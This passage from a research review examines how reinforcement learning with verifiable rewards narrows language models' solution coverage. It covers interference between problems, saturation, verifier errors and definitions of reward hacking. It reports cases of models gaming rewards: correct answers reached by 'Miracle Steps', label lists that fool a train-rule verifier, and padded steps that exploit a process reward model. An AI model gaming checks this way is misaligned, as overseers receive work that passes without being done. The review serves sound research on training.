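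Training on other problems can make a rare correct solution less likely. This happens when K is negative and a success on another problem is reinforced, or when K is positive and a failure on another problem is penalised. The rare solution may therefore lose probability because it is unlike the solutions that work elsewhere, or because it resembles attempts that failed.

Tiny effects from individual updates can add up. Suppose updates on other problems lower the log-probability of every correct solution to two problems by 0.01 per step. After 300 steps, each problem's success rate is about a twentieth of what it was. A problem that started at 30% is now at 1.5%, and the model still solves it within 256 tries 98% of the time. A problem that started at 1% is now at 0.05%, and its chance of being solved within 256 tries has dropped from 92% to 12%.

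To see whether real training does this, Nguyen, La and colleagues drew four responses from the base model to each of about 40,000 training problems, then tracked how each training update changed the probability of the correct ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updates increasingly made these correct responses less likely, an effect the researchers call negative interference. Single-try accuracy rose throughout the 500 training steps, but average pass@256 on four mathematics tests fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The researchers found similar trends in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the interference was worse.

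At 64 problems per step, 500 steps cover at most 32,000 problems, less than one full pass through the training data. The model therefore hardly ever trained on the same problem twice, so nearly all of the decline must have come from updates on other problems.

However, the probe provides little evidence about boundary problems in particular. A problem with a 1% success rate has only a 4% chance of producing a correct solution in four attempts, so easier problems dominate the average. A lower probability for the base model's exact wording also does not prove that the trained model solves the problem less often, since it may have switched to another correct solution.

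Nguyen, La and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. The more the probability of correct solutions to test problems fell between two checkpoints, the more pass@128 fell. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient when discussing it. Both quantities tend to worsen as training continues, so almost anything else that changed steadily during the run would also have correlated with the fall in pass@128.

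The influence formula is a first-order approximation, which can fail over hundreds of steps, but it may hold up fairly well here. In their later work on primacy bias, Nguyen and colleagues compared trained models with linear approximations built around their starting points. The KL divergence between the model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with more than 12 for two models trained by imitation.

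### Winner-take-all and lost variety

Interference can favour easy problems because they produce successes from the start and so shape the early updates. Those updates can make the model less likely to produce any success on harder problems. Nguyen, La and colleagues call this winner-take-all. On MATH-500, they found that accuracy rose on problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model, and fell on problems whose correct solutions were less likely to begin with.

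Qu and colleagues tested how training on one easy problem affects learning on one hard problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned it quickly but took much longer to solve the hard one than when it practised the hard one alone. A related easy problem did far less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up progress or slowed it down. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty alone cannot explain the difference.

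They also trained the model on a mixture of 256 easy problems and 256 hard ones, none of which the base model had solved in 128 tries. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first than when training on them alone, but the number solved levelled off lower. *RL Grokking Recipe*, discussed below, suggests that mixtures might also do badly because each hard problem comes up less often, but that should slow progress rather than lower the level at which it stops. These experiments show how easy problems can prevent a model from learning hard ones, which is slightly different from making it lose successes it already had.

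Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many of its own training problems a model had solved at least once since training began, and compared this with how many the unchanged base model solved in the same number of tries. They did this for a Llama and a Qwen model on two sets of problems. The models in training solved more problems at first, but the base models eventually overtook them.

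During training, the model's first success on a problem came later, on average, than the base model's. This is good evidence that learning on some problems changed how the model answered others. A problem without a success gives no reward signal, so if learning on one problem did not affect the others, the model would answer each problem just as the base model does until it first succeeded. Any KL penalty would only pull it closer to the base model. Its first success should then come as soon, on average, as the base model's.

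Song and colleagues then looked at problems on which every answer so far had been wrong. The models in training had tried fewer different answers to these than the base models had. So once a model learned to concentrate on one answer to the problems it could solve, it also became more repetitive on those it could not. Repeating a wrong answer wastes tries that might have found the right one. The comparison of answers is slightly imprecise because the two models' unsolved problems were not exactly the same, but the count of solved problems does not have this weakness.

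A model that loses a method in this way can also lose the ability to solve some problems. Qwen2.5-Math models answer some problems with Python code and others in ordinary language. Nguyen, La and colleagues found that ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and by the end of training the models used it almost exclusively. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate. The researchers think the switch explains why coverage fell there, but they did not test whether the trained model could solve the lost problems again if prompted to use code.

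The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained kept both methods, but each method earned rewards on its training problems. For the Qwen models, the problems that favoured code may have been too few, or too different from Minerva's, to keep the models using it.

### Practice that adds no coverage

Extra practice on an already solved problem can do a lot for pass@1 and almost nothing for pass@256. Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, express this with the derivative of pass@k, which is how fast it rises as the success rate p increases:

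d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 0.1% adds 22.6 points to its pass@256, while raising it from 1% to 1.1% adds 1.7 points. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is below 1 by only about one part in 700 trillion. By that estimate, further practice on the problem can add almost no coverage. Yuan and colleagues call such practice overtraining.

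However, a problem can produce one success in eight attempts even if its true success rate is far below 1/8. At a true rate of 1%, this happens 7.5% of the time, and pass@256 still has 7.6 points to gain. Yuan and colleagues allow for this by averaging the derivative over all the success rates that could have produced the result, treating every rate as equally likely beforehand. The average is 8.73 after no successes and 0.27 after one, so further practice still has some value after a single success, though about 33 times less. If very low success rates are especially common in the training set, one success is even weaker evidence that the true rate is near 1/8.

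In their 20-epoch run, the share of problems with at least seven successes in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, while single-try accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. So much of the later practice did not help with new problems even on one try. (Under GRPO, groups with eight successes would cause no update, but groups with seven still would.)

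Saturation explains why later updates fail to add coverage, but not why coverage falls. Making a model more reliable on one problem cannot lower its pass@256 on that problem, even if the model ends up using a single method. Total coverage can therefore fall only if the update makes success less likely on at least one other problem.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any single problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k × (1 − p)^(k−1), a factor that is never negative. To a first approximation, an update that raises one metric on that problem therefore cannot lower the other. The two can conflict only when averaged over several problems.

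Barakat and colleagues were studying the opposite trade-off, in which training for pass@k reduces pass@1, but their condition works in both directions. Let a(x) be the product of problem x's pass@1 gradient and the average pass@1 gradient over all problems. A small step along that average gradient lowers pass@k if

the average over problems of k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × a(x) is negative

At k = 256, the weight on a(x) is about 20 for a problem with a 1% success rate and practically zero for one with a 50% success rate. An update can therefore raise the success rate on most problems and still reduce pass@256 if it lowers the success rate on the boundary problems.

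This weighting also limits what the July 2026 diagnostic could prove, even if its figures were sound. Problems that a model solves often can lose most of their success rate without visibly changing pass@256, as in the earlier example of a fall from 30% to 1.5%. Problems out of reach have little coverage to lose. Losses in coverage would therefore appear mainly among boundary problems, whether or not training had a commitment threshold.

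### Telling the explanations apart

Missing successes, interference and saturation can all occur in the same run. If missing successes were the main cause, larger groups should help a lot. With 32 rollouts instead of eight, the chance that a group contains a success on a problem the model solves 1% of the time rises from 7.7% to 27.5%. Yue and colleagues found that this change helped only slightly, which suggests that missing successes are not the whole cause. The test isn't decisive, because nearly three-quarters of the groups of 32 would still contain no success on such a problem.

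Changing the difficulty of the training problems is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on easy problems, on hard problems or on the full set, and measured pass@128:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
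| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones, as both saturation and winner-take-all would predict. The gains over the base model are too small to mean much, since 1.1 points on OlympiadBench is about seven problems. *QuestA* (2025) likewise reports that training on easy problems reduced pass@k, while learning from hard ones was slow because successes were scarce.

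Scarcity is not the only obstacle to learning hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues left out the problems that their trained model never solved, but the model still improved very little on the hardest of the rest, even when it trained only on those, with no easy problems to interfere. They attribute this to the model's continued reliance on what it learned in pretraining, which suits easy problems better. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that a model may need hundreds or thousands of steps on a hard problem before it suddenly improves.

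Training on hard problems can evidently also interfere with performance on easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues observed forgetting during long training on hard problems. After 2,048 steps, pass@128 had fallen overall, although it was still rising for problems that the base model had never solved. Performance may simply fall on whichever problems the model is not trained on.

One result conflicts with the idea that practice on easy problems causes most of the damage. In a single run, Todd Zhou removed the training problems that the base model had failed to solve in eight tries. Pass@256 on held-out boundary problems then fell by 12 points instead of 39. If the idea were right, training only on the easier problems should have made the loss worse. The doubts about that study's figures apply here too, but the conflict is a reason not to treat the harm from easy problems as settled.

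A better test would use many boundary problems with the same success rate under the base model. Researchers would train on half of them and sample all of them hundreds of times at each checkpoint. If both halves declined equally until the first training success, interference would be enough to explain the loss. If problems with an early lucky success then recovered while the rest kept declining, the shortage of successes would matter too. The same experiment could also test the influence formula, which implies that the updates just before a problem was lost should have a more harmful combination of gradient similarity and advantage than those for a similar problem that the model kept.

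## When checkers reward unsound reasoning or reject unusual correct answers

Common solutions can crowd out rare ones even when the verifier never makes a mistake. Real verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a response that earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted, so training also reinforces shortcuts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, which can make training suppress a correct solution because of how the model wrote its answer.

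Under an outcome-only reward, a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a false positive in this sense, even though the answer check worked as intended.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with PPO and a 1-or-0 reward, then read the reasoning behind its correct answers. One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfy an equation for every n. The left side is the result of applying f to n a total of g(n) + 1 times, plus the result of applying g to n a total of f(n) times. The right side is f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

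The model first guessed f(n) = n and g(n) = n, which gave 2 and 1 for the two sides at n = 1. Its second guess, f(n) = n + 1 and g(n) = n, gave 4 and 2. It then wrote down the correct pair without explanation, a jump that Mang and colleagues call a Miracle Step. The model checked this pair only at n = 1, where both sides are 2, and tried to show that no other pair works. In the attempt, it calculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n. This error made its own answer fail the condition for every n above 1, but the model still concluded that the answer was the only solution. The response earns a reward of 1, the same as a full proof would.

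Four annotators went through the model's outputs on four mathematics tests and sorted the flaws in correct answers into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Step | Writes x = 1003 after muddled working | 21 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for all n | 21 |
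| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value counts | 15 |

Some of these are slips that a lenient marker might forgive. A Miracle Step is more serious, because the missing part is the solution.

Mang and colleagues investigated where the answers came from by making the model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining. The evidence is a correlation, and they acknowledge that easy or guessable problems could contribute to the result.

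Outcome-only training rewards a correct answer whether the model recalled it or derived it soundly. Where the model more often gets a problem right by recall, training tends to make recall even more common relative to sound derivation. Derivation has an advantage only on problems whose answers the model cannot recall, and it may be too rare on those problems to earn many rewards.

Models in training often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge and found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts of three models. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed around 30%.

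That does not contradict the improvement in CoT-Pass@K that Wen and colleagues reported. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, correct answers with sound reasoning still rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts. A steady average may also hide progress on individual problems. Ding and colleagues found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were most common on problems a model had only begun to solve, and new problems like these keep entering the average as training continues.

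### Working that does not lead to the answer

Even reasoning that looks sound may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured two properties of written reasoning in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper at the ICML machine-learning conference.

The first is causal importance. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force an answer, and record the probability p_k that the model gives to the answer it originally reached. With p_T as the probability after all T tokens,

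causal importance = the average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. Suppose p_T is 98%. If the probability stays at 2% until halfway through the reasoning and then jumps to 98%, causal importance is about 0.43 (using base-2 logarithms). If the probability is already 90% before the reasoning starts and stays there until it rises to 98% at the end, causal importance is about 0.02.

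The second property is sufficiency. The experimenters delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. Sufficiency is the share of responses for which the two answers agree. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

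They then trained the model to answer the same tasks directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering beat reasoning by about five points on average. On the other tasks, reasoning was ahead by 18 points. So on some tasks the model had learned to answer better without learning to reason better. These were small models, and many of the affected tasks were short manipulations of grids or binary numbers that a model may be able to do without writing out the steps.

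The finding also suggests that measures of solution diversity may be unreliable if they sort responses by their written method. If the written working does not affect the answer, responses with different written methods may differ only in style, and a model could change how it gets its answers without changing what it writes.

### Passing the check without doing the task

In some tasks, the final output itself can pass the checker without solving the problem. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier tests whether the rule labels every train in the problem correctly. A model can pass by listing the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on), but the list can't classify new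 trains.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other attributes, and tested the model's output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 often submitted such lists, while the models the researchers classed as trained without RLVR never did. Of 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like rules but still relied on names, for instance by defining an eastbound train as one with any of several named cars.

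The model families differ in much more than their use of RLVR, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from an experiment in which they trained two copies of one base model identically except for the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned if the objects had been renamed, and it kept widening. The gap stayed near zero when the verifier renamed the objects. The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a verifier can sometimes remove a shortcut without checking the reasoning.

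Scientific questions rarely allow such a neat fix. In an August 2026 audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching for or recalling a candidate and then checking it. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It proposed thallium sulphate and confirmed that its metal content matched, but never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

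The audit covered 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Judges classed 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers as shortcuts, the highest share for any of the models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Among solutions with either right or wrong answers, the shortcut rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

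The judges were a panel of up to three models, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. If those error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overstate the shortcut rate of any model whose true rate was below about 30%. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the missed shortcuts, but this doesn't follow for every model.

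People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested primes near it until the product matched. The audit classed this as searching for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. The model used a valid method that the judges did not expect, rather than guessing.

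Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages guessing and checking, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does, but they ran no training experiment to test this. Their comparisons of successive model versions gave mixed results. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8.

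Telling models not to use shortcuts mainly led them to answer fewer problems and did not improve their solutions. Under the strictest instructions, three leading models' accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models seem to have had few sound derivations to use in place of shortcuts on these problems.

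### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers, which compare a model's answer with a stored one. They used answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, with GPT-4o as the reference marker. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest set.

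Most failures involved answers in unusual forms. A verifier may not recognise that 0.5π equals 90°, or that 180 minutes is three hours. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of false negatives in a large training set. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one of the better rule-based checkers can also misjudge problems with several answers.

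GRPO treats a rejected correct answer as a mistake. Suppose the stored answer is 90° and the checker rejects the equivalent "0.5π". Of eight rollouts, two answer "90°", one answers "0.5π" and five are wrong. The two "90°" rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73. The "0.5π" rollout gets −0.58, the same as the wrong ones, so the update pushes the model away from a correct solution. If the "0.5π" rollout had been the only correct one, the group would have caused no update.

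This does more harm when unusual answers come from unusual methods. If the third rollout used the same geometry as the first two but gave its answer in radians, training only makes the model less likely to use that notation. If it used calculus, where radians are natural, training would also suppress the method. None of these studies measured how often the second case occurs, so it is plausible but not established that false negatives cause models to lose rare methods.

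But the problem is likely to grow. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models and on more varied questions. On general science questions, one verifier accepted fewer than half of the correct answers.

One remedy is to have a small language model recheck answers that the rules reject. In one set of training runs, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. But model judges also make errors, and a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. *Checking the Checkers* cites one judge that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% on a different test but rejected 39.2% of correct responses.

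### When noisy rewards still teach the right thing

A verifier can make many mistakes without ruining training, provided they are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a verifier that accepts any correct response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and any wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Those are also the average rewards of correct and wrong responses. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both and divides by the standard deviation σ, so on average the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

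(TPR − FPR) / σ

The numerator is called Youden's J. If it is positive, training favours correct responses. If it is zero, the reward carries no information, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues saw this reversal when they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

As long as J is positive, random noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. If the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers made its errors at random, its J would be 0.838 − 0.336, or about 0.50. For a problem the model solves half the time, the advantage gap would be about 1.02, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the model would learn roughly half as fast. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) similarly reports that informative noise mainly affects speed. In the model of Rad and colleagues,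 though, the correct method that starts out most common still wins out over rarer ones under random noise.

In practice, verifier errors are seldom random. A rule-based verifier that rejects 0.5π or accepts a list of train labels will do so every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors in a controlled task made learning slow down, level off or collapse, depending on their pattern. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome.

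The earlier formula for methods with different success rates helps explain why, if we replace each method's success rate with the rate at which the verifier accepts that method. The push on a method is then its share of tries multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the model's average.

Suppose a model uses a sound method on 50% of its tries, and the verifier accepts it 86% of the time. On another 2% the model uses a shortcut that always passes, and its other responses always fail. J is 0.86 − 0.04 = 0.82, which looks excellent. The average acceptance rate starts at about 45%, so the push on the sound method is 0.50 × (0.86 − 0.45) ≈ 0.21, and the push on the shortcut is 0.02 × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.01. As the sound method comes to dominate, the average rises to nearly 86% and the push on that method fades, but the shortcut's acceptance rate is still well above average. If the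 model still samples the shortcut often enough, the shortcut will eventually replace the sound method. Such a delay would fit the gap that opened midway through the training run of Helff and colleagues, although they did not test this explanation.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the reward but lowers correctness, and proposes a correction based on checking whether a sample of responses are actually correct.

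A verifier's errors on one problem can also affect what the model does on others. In *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each one, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers that the checker accepted made up about 13% of the responses that would earn a reward. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, though this varied widely between runs, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer clearly came to dominate.

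The reason is the same influence between problems that can erase rare successes. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give it on other problems too, while each problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered. Under their approximate rule, a wrong answer becomes more common when the problems that accept it account for a share of the model's tendency to give it that exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The shares are weighted by how strongly the problems influence each other. Since the pass rate rises during training, an error can spread early and become less common later.

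Fixing the same number of errors can therefore have very different effects. In one experiment, the network reached 98.7% accuracy after the wrong answer shared by all problems was removed, but 90.9% after an equal number of separate errors was removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

If this carries over to reasoning models, training should tend to remove a trick like cancelling the 6s in 16/64, because it gives wrong answers on most other fractions. Jumping to a remembered answer should be harder to remove, because it works on every problem whose answer the model has memorised. This is still speculation, because the network had about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the errors themselves, and the direction of some effects changed with the learning rate.

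### Rewarding the reasoning

An obvious way to fix a reward that ignores the reasoning is to grade the reasoning. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score whole responses from 0 to 10 against it. They then repeated their training run, replacing the 1-or-0 reward with this score.

Verified pass@1024, which counts a success only if the reasoning is also sound, was 62.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 26.7% for the outcome-only model. There were 71% fewer Miracle Steps across the tests (50 against 175). Ordinary pass@1024 was also higher, at about 84% against 58%, so the benefit extended to finding correct answers. Errors that did not affect the answer were more common (118 against 67), probably because the responses were longer and more detailed.

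Gemini also judged which solutions were sound. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.90, and the human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the rubric reward passed on knowledge from a much stronger model, which the outcome-only run did not have. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of the stronger model.

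Grading the reasoning steps also gives the model something new to exploit. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of steps before the first error. Under this kind of rule, a ten-step derivation that goes wrong at step eight scores 7/10, while a three-step response with no detected error scores full marks. The model learned to write down only the steps it was very sure of. It improved faster than the outcome-only model at first, then stalled, and its reasoning had more of the unexplained jumps that the reward was meant to prevent.

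Their main method is cruder and seems harder to game. A sound success earns 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a failure earns −1. Because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group mean, the effect of a 0 changes as the model improves. With one sound success, two flawed ones and five failures, the mean is −0.5, so training reinforces the flawed successes. With five sound successes, two flawed ones and one failure, the mean is +0.5, so training discourages them. The model can therefore use shortcuts early on a problem and drop them later. Models trained this way had fewer flawed successes and scored higher on two AIME contests and a science test.

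Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. In case a model was raising its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also measured sufficiency with any restatement of the question removed, and it still improved. Fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning had a similar effect on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero.

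An overly strict checker may be the greater danger for rare methods. Ding and colleagues found that many models asked to look for flaws flagged trivial ones, such as unsimplified fractions. When Ren and colleagues applied a step-by-step checker to correct solutions, it flagged errors in 53% of those that used no shortcut and passed 15% of those that relied on one. A checker based on the expected derivation might also penalise the model that found the six primes by searching near the sixth root. Mang and colleagues designed their rubrics to accept any valid approach, but they note that their scorer, which stayed fixed during training, may undervalue unfamiliar kinds of valid reasoning.

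## How this differs from other forms of reward hacking

Training can concentrate a model on common solutions even when the verifier makes no mistakes, so "reward hacking" may not be the right name for this. Whether the name fits depends on what the designers wanted and how they define the term.

### Two definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in training, and J_true(π) its average under the reward that the designers really care about. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

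J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A reward can be hacked if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. For example, suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1, but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

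Almost any imperfect reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the harmful policy.

If the designers want only single-try accuracy on the training problems and the verifier makes no mistakes, the training reward and the true reward are the same, so no change in the model's behaviour can raise one and lower the other. In that case, a model that stops solving the handshake problem by addition and always uses multiplication is not reward hacking.

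If the designers also want coverage over 256 tries, going from Model A to Model B in the earlier example looks like the conflict that Skalse and colleagues describe, because it raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256.

However, the definition fits only by analogy, because it requires J_true to be the average of a fixed reward for each response, and pass@k is not such an average. If a model tosses a coin before each response to choose between two policies, its average reward is halfway between theirs. But suppose one policy always solves a problem and the other never does, so their pass@2 scores are 1 and 0. The coin-tossing model succeeds on half its tries, so its pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, not the 0.5 that an average reward would give.

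Solution diversity has the same property. Whether a response adds variety depends on what else the model produces. A model that always multiplies and a model that always adds both have a pairwise diversity of 0, but an even mixture of the two has 0.5. If designers tried to increase variety by giving 1.2 points for a correct addition and 1 for a correct multiplication, the model would earn the most by always adding, which is no more varied than always multiplying.

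One way round this is to treat a batch of 256 responses as a single action. The training reward is then the share of the batch that is correct, and the true reward is 1 if at least one response is correct. The definition of reward hacking now applies, but only to the batch as a whole, so no single response can be identified as the hack.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The training reward must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the training reward does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

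J_true(trained policy) < J_true(base policy)

In one simulation, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic. Higher speeds normally mean shorter journeys, but the trained cars blocked the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, the cars waiting to join stood still, and total commuting time was far longer than with human drivers.

This test suits research on RLVR, which already compares trained models with their base models. If we loosely treat pass@k as the true reward, the result depends on k, because the pass@k curves of trained and base models often cross. The test also misses losses that happen partway through training. Zhou and Li's PPO model would not count as a case of hacking, because its solution coverage fell steeply during training but ended slightly above the base model's.

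Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish a policy that hacks from a reward that is hackable. They call a reward hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy. By this standard, an outcome-only reward with a perfect verifier is not hackable with respect to coverage, because a model with the highest possible reward would solve every training problem on every try. Coverage falls because real training does not reach this maximum. With a flawed reward model, by contrast, better optimisation can make the outcome worse.

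### Exploiting a learned reward model

A learned reward model is a network that predicts how good a response is, and its predictions can be badly wrong for responses unlike those it learned from. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used one called a process reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and the process reward model gave up to 1 point for each step of the working. Training added up the step points, so a few extra steps could earn more reward than a correct answer.

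The model wrote more steps. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later wrote "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. Even poor steps added to the score, so the response collected about 146 points. As responses grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

Accuracy on the MATH test was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with the answer reward alone. With the step scores added, it was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further after that.

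Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so that a step can lose points but never gain them. The other replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. These differences cancel when added together:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_last = r₁

The total therefore equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. The formula leaves out the final step, which the answer reward covers. With both fixes, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly above the result for the answer reward alone.

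In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also blamed adding up the step scores. When they did so, training collapsed at about training step 25. Using the lowest step score instead kept training stable for much longer, but around training step 270 a model trained without an answer check began to reply with "Thank you" or nothing. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and gave the best test results. However, a run that doubled the weight of the learned scores still collapsed after the answer check had accepted some long, repetitive responses.

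### Interfering with the check

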